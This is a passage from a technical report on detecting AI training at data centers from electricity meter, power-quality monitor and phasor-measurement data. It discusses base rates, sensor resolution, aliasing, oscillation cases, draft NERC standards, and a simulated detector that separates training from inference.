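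No published study appears to distinguish data centers from other customers by interval data alone, let alone training sites from other data centers. Utilities identify the data centers first and then study their load. UK Power Networks found its data centers through desk research and used addresses and public sources to sort them into company-owned and colocation sites. It also keeps standard half-hourly profiles for commercial, industrial, domestic and data center customers, which it uses to model sites that have not yet connected. Dominion's forecast, as Blackwell describes it, likewise uses more than 11 years of readings from customers that the utility already knows are data centers. These labeled records would be good for testing a classifier, but they don't show which sites run AI training, so a classifier could learn at most to recognize data centers.

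### How many flagged sites would be training?

Even a good test gives weak evidence when the activity it detects is rare. In a hypothetical case with illustrative numbers, 100 of 10,000 sites with flat loads (1%) train large models. A test on their meter data correctly classifies 95% of the sites that train and 95% of those that don't.

The test flags 95 of the 100 training sites. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 sites. Of the 590 flagged sites, only 95 train, so the probability that a flagged site is training is

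$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%$$

That is 16 times better than picking a flat site at random, so the test is useful for deciding where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. For a flagged site to have an even chance of being a training site, the test would have to clear 99% of non-training sites instead of 95%.

The share of flagged sites that are actually training depends heavily on how many of the flat-load sites train to begin with. If 10% did, the same test would be right about roughly 68% of the sites it flagged. An investigator can raise that starting share by first narrowing the list, for example to sites with large cooling plants or known deliveries of AI chips.

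A second test would also help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If two independent tests with 95% accuracy both flagged a site, the probability that it was a training site would rise to 78%. Repeating the same test a month later would add almost nothing, because a smelter that looked like a training site the first time will look like one again.

The 95% in this example is optimistic. Load factor alone barely separates training sites from other sites with flat loads, so a flag based on it would leave the probability close to the original 1%.

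### Searches for hidden loads

Utilities and police have searched consumption records for hidden activity before, with mixed results. The largest recent case concerns illegal bitcoin mining in Malaysia. *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (The Block, 2025) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises that had stolen power for mining between 2020 and August 2025. The theft cost the utility 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion), or roughly $80,000 per site.

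According to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025), the utility has begun to meter the transformers that supply whole neighborhoods, to find abnormal consumption and energy gaps. A gap arises when a transformer delivers more energy than its customers' meters record, beyond the normal losses in the wires. Daily Express' *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* (2025) adds that the utility keeps a database of suspicious premises, which it uses to decide where to send inspectors. The records identify suspected sites, and inspectors find the mining machines by entering the buildings. Calculating the method's error rate would require the number of inspections that found nothing as well as the number of mines found.

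This approach works because the miners steal electricity. A training site that pays its bills leaves no gap between the readings at the transformer and at the customer's meter, and a site with its own generators may leave no record with the utility at all. Academic methods for detecting theft have a similar limit. *EnThM* compares smart-meter readings with running averages to judge whether consumption looks legitimate, and other researchers train classifiers on customers' daily use. Both look for departures from normal consumption, so they have little to detect at a training site whose load has been flat since it opened.

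The public utility in Sacramento, California, SMUD, used a cruder signal, high monthly consumption, to search for indoor cannabis until a court ended the program. Over about a decade, it searched the smart-meter data of its 650,000 customers and gave police more than 33,000 tips about high users. If each tip concerned a different customer, that was about one customer in 20. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the threshold for suspicion was 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 and then fell steadily. The 2014 threshold equals an average load of just under 10 kW. SMUD's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use.

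The threshold also led police to innocent people. AsAmNews' *Judge rules police can't use electricity data to hunt pot grows* (2025) describes police targeting a Vietnamese American man whose high consumption came from medical equipment. Text messages in evidence showed utility officials noting the Asian ethnicity of some high-usage households, which raised the risk of racial profiling. When a weak signal flags many households, prejudice can influence which ones officials pursue.

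In November 2025 a county judge ordered the program to stop. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented three of the petitioners, says the court found that the utility and the police had violated a state privacy statute. The statute bars the disclosure of residents' electricity data, with narrow exceptions. AsAmNews adds that speculative sharing did not count as part of an "ongoing investigation".

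The ruling covers one state's law on household data, and companies may have weaker protection, though operators would still object. In practice, outsiders get utility data on large customers either in anonymized form or through regulatory cases, where a utility has to answer questions from the other parties. The British records are anonymized and hide every site's name and megawatts. Abbott's figures for individual customers' contracts came from answers in regulatory cases and give contracted demand, not interval readings.

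A government that wanted to check for AI training would probably need a specific law or a treaty to obtain the meter readings themselves. The Sacramento judgment suggests that a request for one named site's records, made after satellite images or building permits had raised a suspicion, would be easier to defend in court than a search through every customer's meter data.

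## What can power-quality monitors and grid sensors show?

Billing meters average out the iterations of a training job, but utilities also have faster instruments for running the network and investigating faults, and some of these can record every iteration. However, most of the faster instruments are on high-voltage lines, and many machines besides training clusters make power oscillate.

### From control-room readings to raw waveforms

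| Instrument | Time resolution | What it stores | Usual location | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room telemetry | One reading every 1–5 seconds | Power, voltage, current | Substations | Yes |
| Power-quality monitor | 0.2-second, 3-second and 10-minute values | Voltage, distortion, flicker, short waveforms of disturbances | Some substations and large customers | Usually only the 10-minute values |
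| PMU | 30, 60 or 120 reports a second | Size and timing of the voltage and current waves | Transmission substations | Yes |
| Point-on-wave recorder | Hundreds to tens of thousands of samples a second | The raw waveform | Transmission substations, power plants | Usually only after a trigger |

Control-room telemetry at one reading a second could just follow the 0.4 Hz swing on Dominion's network, with 2.5 readings per cycle. At one reading every two seconds, the swing would look like a ten-second cycle. At one every five seconds, the load would look constant because the readings would be exactly two cycles apart. At these slower rates, an operator might notice the readings varying but couldn't work out the iteration frequency from them.

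Utilities install power-quality monitors to investigate flickering lights, distorted voltage and damaged equipment. These monitors sample voltage and current thousands of times a second, then condense the samples into values that cover longer intervals. Under the international standard for these monitors, the basic value on a 60 Hz network covers 12 cycles, or 0.2 seconds. The monitor combines 15 of these into a 3-second value and also calculates 10-minute values, which are the ones utilities usually keep.

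The 0.2-second values would preserve 99% of a 0.4 Hz swing. The 3-second values would preserve 16% and, because of aliasing, show the swing as a 15-second cycle. The 10-minute values would preserve at most 0.13%. A power-quality monitor is therefore fast enough to record training iterations, but only if someone sets it to store the 0.2-second power values. Some monitors also keep the highest and lowest short readings in each 10-minute block, which would show the size of a swing but not its frequency.

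The frequency analysis built into these monitors doesn't help, for a reason that also matters for PMUs. When a load swings at a frequency $\Delta f$, the mains wave, at $f_0 = 60$ Hz, grows and shrinks slightly at the same rate. If the change is a fraction $k$ of the wave's size, then

$$[1+k\cos(2\pi\Delta f\,t)]\cos(2\pi f_0 t)=\cos(2\pi f_0 t)+\tfrac{k}{2}\cos(2\pi(f_0+\Delta f)t)+\tfrac{k}{2}\cos(2\pi(f_0-\Delta f)t)$$

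The swing appears in the raw waveform as two weak waves, called sidebands, on either side of 60 Hz. For a 0.4 Hz swing, they lie at 59.6 and 60.4 Hz. Separating them from the mains wave takes a record at least 2.5 seconds long, but a monitor's standard spectrum uses only 0.2 seconds of data, so its lines are 5 Hz apart. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that power-quality and flicker meters generally lack the resolution to measure oscillations in narrow frequency bands, and that many would need significant redesign. Since the monitors already take enough samples, I suspect much of the redesign would be in software and storage.

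Most transmission utilities have phasor measurement units (PMUs), which report continuously. An analyst can calculate a site's power from PMU data only if the unit measures both the voltage and the current on the line that feeds the site. A PMU that measures only the voltage at a substation gives much weaker evidence.

Point-on-wave recorders keep the most detail, but most of them are fault recorders that wait for a trigger. NERC's *PRC-002-3*, a since-replaced rule for recorders on the transmission network, called for triggers on unusually high current or low voltage. It accepted a record of two cycles before the trigger, three after it and the last cycle of the fault, a tenth of a second in total. A training job's regular power swings would rarely set off such a trigger, and if they did, the record would be too short to contain one iteration. Engineers could set the recorders to trigger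 on oscillations instead, but Chatterjee (2026) calls this usually difficult in *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a set of answers to questions from a webinar audience.

Continuous waveform recording avoids the trigger problem but produces a lot of data. In a Dominion pilot that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, 66 substations recorded 16 samples per mains cycle and generated about 3.9 terabytes a day. Sending a day's data over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes almost nine hours. Substations can instead analyze the waveform on site and send only the results, such as the frequency, size and duration of any oscillation. Even a full power record for detecting training would be small, since five readings a second of one site's power come to less than 2 megabytes a day.

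### How well PMUs capture data center oscillations

The April 2026 report by Chatterjee and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is the most thorough public test of PMUs for this purpose. It combines theory, simulation and laboratory tests of a commercial unit.

The reporting rate and internal filter of a phasor measurement unit (PMU) limit which oscillations it can show. A unit that reports 30 times a second can't correctly show anything above 15 Hz. To estimate the size of the 60 Hz wave, a PMU also processes a stretch of waveform and filters out frequencies far from 60 Hz. The sidebands of a slow swing lie close to 60 Hz and pass through, but those of a 20 Hz oscillation lie at 40 and 80 Hz, and the filter removes most of them.

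The international standard for PMUs defines a P class, designed for fast response, and an M class, designed for accuracy and better rejection of interference. At the usual reporting rates, P-class units must measure oscillations from 0.1 to 2 Hz, and M-class units from 0.1 to 5 Hz, with a combined error in size and timing of no more than 3%. Raising the reporting rate from 30 to 60 reports per second does not extend either range.

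In the laboratory, the researchers generated artificial waveforms with a known oscillation and fed them to the commercial PMU:

| Oscillation | 30 reports a second | 60 reports a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | Preserved | Preserved |
| 8 Hz | Minimal loss (P-class), larger loss (M-class) | 9% lost in both classes |
| 15 Hz | Not visible | Noticeable loss, larger in M-class |
| 27 Hz | Not visible | 72% lost (P-class), nearly all lost (M-class) |

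These losses matter to a utility that wants to enforce a limit on oscillations. In one simulation, a 20 Hz oscillation of 4.8 MW, calculated from the waveform, exceeded a utility's proposed limit of 3.5 MW but appeared to comply in phasor data at 120 reports a second. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) therefore recommends using PMUs and waveform recorders together. Jenkins, who wrote this summary of the work, is a program manager at the US Department of Energy, which funded it.

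When the researchers repeated the simulation with a 1 Hz oscillation, however, the waveform and phasor data gave essentially the same result. Production training iterations are expected to repeat at 0.1 to 1 Hz, which is within the guaranteed range of both PMU classes. For a job with an iteration frequency of 0.4 Hz, a P-class unit would also accurately show the harmonics up to 2 Hz. A PMU would miss or understate only the faster ripple, at 5 to 30 Hz, that gradient accumulation may add within each iteration.

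An engineer in the webinar audience pointed out that an oscillation is often less than 1% of the total signal and asked whether the standard requires enough accuracy to measure it. Chatterjee replied that limits on oscillations concern large ones, which doesn't answer the question for a detector that looks for small ones. A constant error in a PMU's readings would matter little, because it wouldn't add or hide lines in the spectrum. Random noise would limit how small an oscillation the detector could find, but a longer record reduces the noise's effect if the iteration frequency holds steady.

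### The crypto mine that seemed to oscillate at 7.5 Hz

In the best-documented case of a misleading PMU record, a 50 MW swing at about 23 Hz at a Texas crypto mine appeared as 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz in PMU data reported 30 times a second. ERCOT got the true figures from a fault recorder at the mine's grid connection, which stored the waveform at 1,200 samples a second (20 per mains cycle).

The PMU showed the wrong frequency because of aliasing. A 23 Hz oscillation is too fast to capture with 30 reports a second, so it appears at the difference between the two, 7 Hz, which is close to what the PMU showed. The PMU's filter made the swing look half its real size.

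ERCOT could correct the error only because it had the waveform. An analyst with only the PMU record couldn't tell whether a 7.5 Hz line came from an oscillation at 7.5, 22.5, 37.5 or 52.5 Hz. Chatterjee and colleagues note that utilities have still found such false frequencies useful as a warning that something was wrong.

Aliasing could also produce a false sign of training. An oscillation at 29.6 or 30.4 Hz would appear at 0.4 Hz in a record with 30 reports a second. The filter would remove most of it, but the remaining 2% of a 50 MW oscillation would still be 1 MW, enough to produce a clear line. Before treating a slow line in PMU data as an iteration frequency, an analyst should check it against a waveform record, even a short one, or at least against data from the same unit at 60 reports a second.

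### Fast oscillation is not a sign of training

The electronics that convert power for computers can oscillate regardless of what the computers are doing. The converters adjust their current many times a second to keep their output steady, and these adjustments can reinforce each other if they interact badly with the electrical network or with other converters.

In June 2022, staff at three Dominion substations noticed flickering lights. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues traced the flicker to a 14.7 Hz oscillation that lasted about two hours and was strongest around a cluster of data centers. The stored data had only 30 reports a second, too few to distinguish 14.7 Hz from 15.3 Hz. A fault recorder happened to trigger and save six minutes of waveform around the start of the oscillation, which confirmed 14.7 Hz.

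The oscillation began after four units at a nearby hydroelectric plant shut down and stopped soon after operators changed the setting of a STATCOM, a device that steadies voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power. The researchers found from months of older data that the network near the data centers had a natural response at 10 to 11 Hz. As conditions changed, that response died away more and more slowly, until it became unstable and turned into a sustained oscillation at 14.7 Hz. The data center's owner confirmed that the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies caused the oscillation.

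A similar problem occurred at a Meta facility in 2017. Cheerla reports that an interaction between the servers' power supplies and the building's electrical network produced components at 49 and 71 Hz, measured at the switchboard and the racks. These are 11 Hz below and above the 60 Hz mains frequency, so they match the sidebands of a single 11 Hz oscillation.

Both oscillations fall in the 5 to 30 Hz band, where gradient accumulation could also produce a ripple. The job in the earlier example, which processes eight pieces in 0.7 seconds, would have a ripple at about 11 Hz. A spectral line in this band is therefore poor evidence of training unless the record also shows the slower iteration cycle.

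Several details in a record can help separate the two causes:

- The 14.7 Hz oscillation was mainly in reactive power, whereas the 0.4 Hz swing at another Dominion site was almost entirely in active power, because computing changes how much work the chips do.
- The frequency of a control oscillation can follow the state of the grid. In the Dominion case, it fell from 14.8 to 14.6 Hz as the voltage recovered. A training job gets its rhythm from its software and hardware, which have no reason to respond to a small change in voltage.
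- A job that switches between two power levels produces a series of evenly spaced lines, while a smooth oscillation produces mainly one.

None of these is decisive. Mishra and colleagues found other episodes in which the fast oscillation started and stopped with no visible change in the network, so the absence of a visible grid change doesn't prove that software caused the oscillation.

### What voltage alone can show

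Measuring a site's power requires access to its supply line. Voltage is much easier to measure, because everyone on the same part of the network shares it and a sensor can plug into an ordinary outlet. When a load draws more current, the voltage around it falls slightly. The relative change is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V}\approx\frac{R\,\Delta P+X\,\Delta Q}{V^2}$$

where $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ are the changes in active and reactive power, and $R$ and $X$ are the resistance and reactance of the network that supplies the site. Engineers summarize the strength of that network as its fault level, which is $V^2/\sqrt{R^2+X^2}$. The higher the fault level, the less the voltage moves.

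If a site's load on a local distribution line swings by 5 MW while its reactive power stays constant, the voltage changes by 0.39%, or about half a volt at a 120-volt outlet. This assumes a fault level of 250 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and a grid reactance $X$ five times the resistance $R$. It would take about 9,000 H100s, each dropping by 560 watts, to produce that swing, and their servers would together draw roughly 9 MW at full load.

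Utilities judge such voltage changes by how much they make lights flicker. A flicker meter imitates the response of an incandescent lamp and the human eye, and calculates a severity score every 10 minutes. People typically find flicker irritating at a score of 1, and planners often aim for 0.9 or less on distribution networks. At an iteration frequency of 0.4 Hz, the voltage steps twice every 2.5 seconds, or 48 times a minute. At that rate, steps of about 1% give a score of 1 on a 120-volt system, so steps of 0.39% give about 0.4.

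A site could train for months without drawing a complaint or giving the utility a reason to act. Flicker scores give little weight to the frequencies that matter most for detecting training, because the eye is far more sensitive to flicker near 9 Hz than to slow changes. A low score is therefore no evidence that a site isn't training.

The result depends heavily on the network. If the fault level were 100 MVA, the same swing would change the voltage by 0.98% and bring the score to about 1. At 250 MVA, a reactive power swing of only 1 megavolt-ampere reactive (MVAr), in step with the 5 MW swing, would double the voltage change to 0.78%.

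The signal fades quickly with distance. On a high-voltage line with a fault level of 3,000 MVA and $X$ ten times $R$, the 5 MW swing would change the voltage by about 0.017%, or 0.02 volts at a 120-volt outlet. An observer would need a sensor on the same local line to detect it, or a record long enough for a weak but steady spectral line to stand out from the noise.

Voltage also reflects the combined effects of every nearby load. In the records from the 14.7 Hz case, voltage at one of the data center substations dropped sharply once every second, and for about ten seconds in every minute the drops were much deeper. This produced spectral lines at 1 Hz and its multiples, in the middle of the band where researchers look for training. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a data center's duty cycle could be the cause, but they did not identify the source. I think equipment that runs on a clock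 is a more likely explanation, because the drops fell at the start of each second and the deeper bursts came exactly a minute apart, whereas training iterations vary in length.

Sensors at several outlets could help locate the source of a voltage swing, because the swing is larger closer to the source, but they could not show what kind of machine caused it.

### The dispute over harmonics in homes

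Server power supplies draw a distorted 60 Hz current that includes extra waves at multiples of 60 Hz, called mains harmonics. These are separate from the multiples of the iteration frequency in a training job's power spectrum. Strong mains harmonics can overheat motors and transformers.

In December 2024, Bloomberg News published an analysis of readings from Whisker Labs sensors in homes across the United States. It found that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data center activity. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, questioned the accuracy of Whisker Labs' claims and the assumptions behind them.

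The pattern is suggestive, but distance alone is weak evidence that data centers cause the distortion. A circle with a 50-mile radius can contain an entire metropolitan area, and data centers cluster near cities, which have many other sources of distortion, including homes and factories. A sensor in an outlet also picks up distortion from the household's own electronics. A stronger test would compare readings from the same homes before and after a data center opened, and include measurements at the data center's grid connection.

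Even if Bloomberg's explanation is right, harmonics are of little use for finding training, because ordinary cloud servers have similar power supplies, as do many chargers, televisions and solar installations. Distortion can at most suggest a large amount of power electronics nearby.

### Which sites have these instruments?

The largest sites connect to the transmission network, where PMUs and fault recorders are most common, but the line that feeds a particular site may still lack one. In the 14.7 Hz case, Dominion had no measurements at one of the three data center substations.

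New US rules should close much of this gap for large sites. In 2026, NERC (2026) issued a Level 3 alert, which tells utilities and grid operators to take specific steps against a serious risk. The alert covers fault recording, and the list in Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* includes dynamic fault recording devices. NERC was also drafting permanent standards, which the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), wanted by the end of the year.

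CLO-003, one of the three standards, covers recorders. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a set of slides by an ERCOT engineer, describes the August draft. The draft requires the owner of the main transformer supplying a site to install a fault recorder and a dynamic disturbance recorder, both covering all three phases, on the transformer's high-voltage side or at the common point of connection. The owner must also synchronize the clocks, provide the data on request and repair failed equipment.

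Dynamic disturbance recorders matter most for detecting training. Under NERC's existing rules for the transmission network, they run continuously and store at least 30 values a second. If the final version of CLO-003 sets a similar rate, every covered site will have a record sampled often enough to show its training iterations.

Another draft standard, CLO-001, would require owners to tell grid planners the expected uses or behavior of their computing equipment and to update this information at least every 13 months. A planner could then compare a site's declared use with its recorded power. But the standards are meant to protect the grid, and Meier does not describe any requirement to make that comparison or to share the data with anyone who monitors AI.

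NERC's board adopted the standards on 26 October 2026, but Cheerla notes that they are not yet enforceable. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that they still need approval from FERC, and that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November.

PJM submitted a separate proposal the same month, but it is unclear whether it includes a recorder requirement. In a September presentation, PJM (2026) listed disturbance monitoring under NERC's CLO-003. Cheerla reports that the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, plans to require higher-resolution recorders because PMUs miss the faster oscillations.

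The NERC standards apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. A site with tens of thousands of H100s could be exempt, by the rule of thumb that 10 MW supports roughly 10,000 of them. A 60 MW site that connects at 69 kilovolts could also be exempt.

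A site of a few megawatts usually takes its power from a distribution line, where PMUs are rare. The utility will have a billing meter and probably control-room readings for the whole line, which also serves other customers. The site's owner may have much better data from the meters in its switchgear and backup supplies, but these rules don't require the owner to share it.

Utilities could measure such a site with the portable power-quality monitors they already use to investigate customers' complaints, connecting one at the site's supply for a few weeks. If the monitor stored a power reading every 0.2 seconds, it would be fast enough for the detector that Kimpson and colleagues propose.

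## Can a detector tell training from inference in a site's power record?

In simulation, a detector can tell training from inference, even with a meter much slower than the phasor measurement units at many substations. Nobody has yet published a test on a real site's record. The most developed detector, from Kimpson and colleagues, is for an inspector who has a single power record for a whole site and wants to check the owner's declaration that the site only runs inference.

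### The simulated site

Kimpson and colleagues had no power records from large sites, so they generated artificial ones. They took the training part of their model from Ko and Zhu, who built it to study whether data centers could set off oscillations across a grid. They kept Ko and Zhu's iteration frequencies of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz and 30% drop in power. The lengths and power levels of the iterations also vary slightly at random.

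Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to represent the lasting slowdowns of real jobs. In their version, iteration $i$ lasts

$$T_i = \frac{1}{f_0\,g_i\,(1+\xi_i)}$$

where $f_0$ is the job's usual iteration frequency, $\xi_i$ is a new random error of about 10% in every iteration, and $g_i$ is a factor that wanders around 1 and takes about 50 iterations to forget a change. Of the two, only the drift moves the center of the job's spectral line.

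One large job takes 90% of the computing power at the simulated site. Four small training jobs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. Ko and Zhu call this split an educated estimate and say they discussed it with data center developers.

The comparison site is identical, except that inference replaces the large training job. Ko and Zhu had left inference out because they considered it small, intermittent and mostly housed elsewhere, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model. As a share of peak power, it is

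$$P(t) = 0.5 + 0.4\,[1+0.4\,u(t)]\,b(t) + \text{prompt pulses}$$

The 0.5 is the average load. The term $b(t)$ is random fluctuation spread across frequencies from 0.1 to 4 Hz, representing the generation of answers to a changing mix of requests. The term $u(t)$ makes that fluctuation grow and shrink over about five seconds. The pulses last a tenth of a second and represent new prompts being read, which arrive at random about every 12.5 seconds.

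Nothing in this formula repeats at a fixed rate, so the spectrum of simulated inference has no line. But between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, where the detector searches, simulated inference power fluctuates more than simulated training power. The size of the swings would therefore mislead an inspector, so the detector has to look for regularity instead.

### How the detector follows a moving line

If a line drifts by 0.06 Hz during a five-minute record, its power spreads over almost 20 of the spectrum's 0.003 Hz steps and may no longer stand out. A shorter record has coarser frequency resolution but leaves less time for drift.

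The detector cuts the 300-second record into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each starting eight seconds after the one before. It computes a spectrum for each frame in steps of 1/16 Hz, which gives 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

Next, it measures how far each frequency stands out within its own frame:

$$L_{kj} = \ln S_{kj} - \ln \tilde S_j$$

Here $S_{kj}$ is the strength of the swing at frequency $k$ in frame $j$, and $\tilde S_j$ is the median strength of the 23 frequencies in that frame. A frequency at the median scores 0, and one 2.7 times as strong scores 1. Dividing by the median stops a general rise in the site's fluctuations from looking like a line.

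The last step is to find the best path through the frames. A path picks one frequency in each frame. It collects the contrast at every frequency it passes through and pays a penalty for every step up or down between frames. The score of the whole record is that of the best path:

$$V=\max_{p}\;\frac{C(p)-M(p)}{36},\qquad C(p)=\sum_{j=1}^{36}L_{p(j),\,j},\qquad M(p)=\sum_{j=2}^{36}\bigl|p(j)-p(j-1)\bigr|$$

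Here $p(j)$ is the index, from 1 to 23, of path $p$'s frequency in frame $j$. $C$ is the path's total contrast over the 36 frames, and $M$ is its movement penalty, 1 point per step of 0.0625 Hz. If a 1 Hz job slows by 6%, its line moves by one step. Following the line adds 1 point to $M$ once, which lowers the score by only 0.03 after division by 36 frames. A path that stayed at the old frequency would lose the line's contrast in every remaining frame. Following random fluctuations brings no such gain, because a frequency that happens to be strong in one frame is usually ordinary in the next.

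The program uses dynamic programming to find the best of $23^{36}$ possible paths, or about $10^{49}$, with fewer than 20,000 comparisons. For each frequency in a frame, it works out the best score of any path that ends there, using only the 23 best scores from the previous frame, and discards the other paths. Sonar engineers used the same approach to follow drifting tones underwater, and astronomers later adopted it to search for gravitational waves.

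The detector reports training when $V$ exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91 so that only 1% of the simulated inference sites exceeded it. A path that never changes frequency must average about 2.5 times the median strength to reach it. One inference record in the paper still scored 0.73, because even pure noise contains a best path.

### Detection rates in the simulations

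The test used 200 five-minute records of training and 200 of inference at each level of drift, measured as the standard deviation of the iteration frequency. The detector identified every training record up to a drift of 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz.

A simpler filter that looks for one tall, fixed peak in the spectrum caught 98% of the jobs that didn't drift, 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz, and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A second standard test, which requires the swing to stay almost perfectly periodic for the whole five minutes, caught at most 3% at any drift, because the random errors in iteration length alone made the swing too irregular.

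This advantage might be smaller at a real site, depending on how far the jobs there drift. Daily temperature changes shift a job's speed by 1% or 2%, or at most 0.02 Hz for a 1 Hz job. Only faults that slow a job by tens of percent would produce a drift of 0.1 to 0.4 Hz. The 0.2 Hz peaks at the data center on Dominion's network drifted in December 2024 but stayed fixed in 2025, so the simple filter might have done well in some months and badly in others.

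To find out how much better any detector could do, Kimpson and colleagues built a benchmark that used the exact average spectra of simulated training and inference, which no inspector would have. The benchmark caught every training record at every drift, and their detector came within four percentage points of it. The perfect score also shows that the two kinds of simulated record are very easy to tell apart. The result is therefore good evidence that their detector can follow a moving line, but much weaker evidence of how often it would mistake real inference for training.

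The 1% false-alarm rate is also approximate. Two of the 200 inference records exceeded the threshold, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.6%.

### Which meters are fast enough

The detection rate stayed near 100% with 20, 10, 5 and 2 readings a second but fell to 33% with one. With 20 readings a second, averaging over half a second gave 94% detection and averaging over one second gave 32%, because a one-second average removes a 1 Hz swing completely.

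Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out swings above 1 Hz, the fastest it can show correctly at that rate. Half of the simulated jobs were faster. A 1.3 Hz job appears at 0.7 Hz through aliasing, and the detector finds this false line, which is enough to show that something repeats. A meter with a sharp anti-aliasing filter would remove the 1.3 Hz swing, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

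The instruments are either much faster or much slower than this limit. PMUs and continuous disturbance recorders take 30 or more readings a second, so they would work if they cover the line that feeds the site. The 0.2-second values from a power-quality monitor would also work if someone stores them. The monitor's 3-second values, control-room telemetry and all billing meters are too slow. A recorder that keeps only a tenth of a second after a trigger is fast enough, but its record is much shorter than the five minutes needed.

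A meter's precision matters less than its speed. The simulated meter had random errors of about 0.5% of its average reading, but the inference load's fluctuations had roughly 10,000 times the spectral power of these errors in the band the detector searches. This is reassuring for PMUs, whose accuracy at small swings is uncertain. Resonances in the site's own electrical network could harm detection more. With a simulated network that removed at least 90% of the swing around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

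The detector's search band may need to extend lower, because the most common frequency at the Dominion site was 0.2 Hz and the band starts at 0.3 Hz. The detector might still find a job at that frequency through its harmonics at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector can extend the band downward by using longer frames, though the line then has more time to drift within each frame.

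### From five-minute windows to a decision about a site

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, a site that never trains will produce about three false alarms a day. The chance of at least one is 94%, so an inspector who acted on any single alarm would wrongly accuse nearly all such sites within a day.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one test of the whole run. They first compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training job. This gives a p-value, roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high. They then convert it into a multiplier:

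$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of the 5,000 scores}\ge V}{5001},\qquad e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The test multiplies the $e$ values together as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If there is no training, $e$ averages 1, so the test is like a series of fair bets in which the inspector stakes everything each time. The chance that such bets ever multiply the starting stake by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the inspector watches.

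In 2,000 simulated days without a large training job, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% per day (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%). A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparison windows multiplies the product by 35, so two such windows in a row (ten minutes of data) are enough to raise an alarm. Deliberate concealment lowers the detection rate but requires extra compute.

The test works best if the training run starts when monitoring does. An inference window has a 75% chance of lowering the product, and after a day of inference the product is typically around $10^{-24}$. A training job that began on the second day would first have to raise the product back to its starting value, which would take about an hour and a half at the fastest rate. After a month of inference, it would take almost 40 hours. The simplest fix is to restart the product every day, but each restart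 brings a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm. An inspector watching 100 sites would then expect a false alarm about once every ten days.

The guarantee also assumes that false alarms in different windows are unrelated. At a real site, a machine with a regular cycle could produce a high score in every window for weeks, and the test would count each score as new evidence.

### Loads that imitate training

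The strongest reason for caution comes from the researchers' own test of loads that resemble training. They used more than the path score, calculating eight measures of regularity for each record, combining them in two ways, and training a third classifier on the shape of the power curve. All three methods separated ordinary simulated training from inference perfectly.

They then generated 200 records for each of five loads that were not complete training runs:

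- a program that performs every step of training and then throws away the change to the weights
- a program that calculates gradients but never updates the weights
- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- a 0.4 Hz cycle in the hardware that controls chip power
- inference whose requests rise and fall in a regular 0.9 Hz rhythm

Each of the three methods labeled all five loads as training in at least 97% of the records.

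Some of these results were inevitable because, in the simulation, the program that throws away its updates has exactly the same power record as real training. The repeating calculation is simulated as a training record with smoother transitions. The test therefore shows a limit of the measurement more than how often such loads occur. If two activities draw power in the same pattern, a better algorithm or a faster meter on the same cable won't tell them apart.

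A site that follows the rules has no reason to throw away its training updates, so the ordinary cases are more worrying. Kimpson and colleagues measured a real power-control cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on a single A100, which appeared whenever the chip's load varied. This cycle is an unlikely explanation for the swing at the Dominion site, even though that swing's 0.4 Hz frequency is in the same range. Controllers on separate chips aren't synchronized, so their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips. If 27,000 chips each swung by 100 watts, the total would be about 16 kW, compared with the 10 to 15 MW that Dominion recorded.

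Inference can also draw power in a regular cycle. Some operators dedicate servers to reading prompts, and others process large batches of documents offline. Under steady demand, both workloads can repeat the same sequence of calculation and data transfer. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a list of known cycles for each site and discount them, as gravitational-wave astronomers do with interference from their own instruments. Making the list requires access to the site, and inspectors could easily dismiss a training job whose frequency matched an entry.

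Even a few regular loads could account for most of the false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 rule-following sites have a steady machine cycle in the search band, the run-level test would wrongly flag probably all 20 in a day, but only about one of the other 980. Its 0.1% false-alarm rate applies only to sites that resemble the simulated inference.

### What the simulations leave unproven

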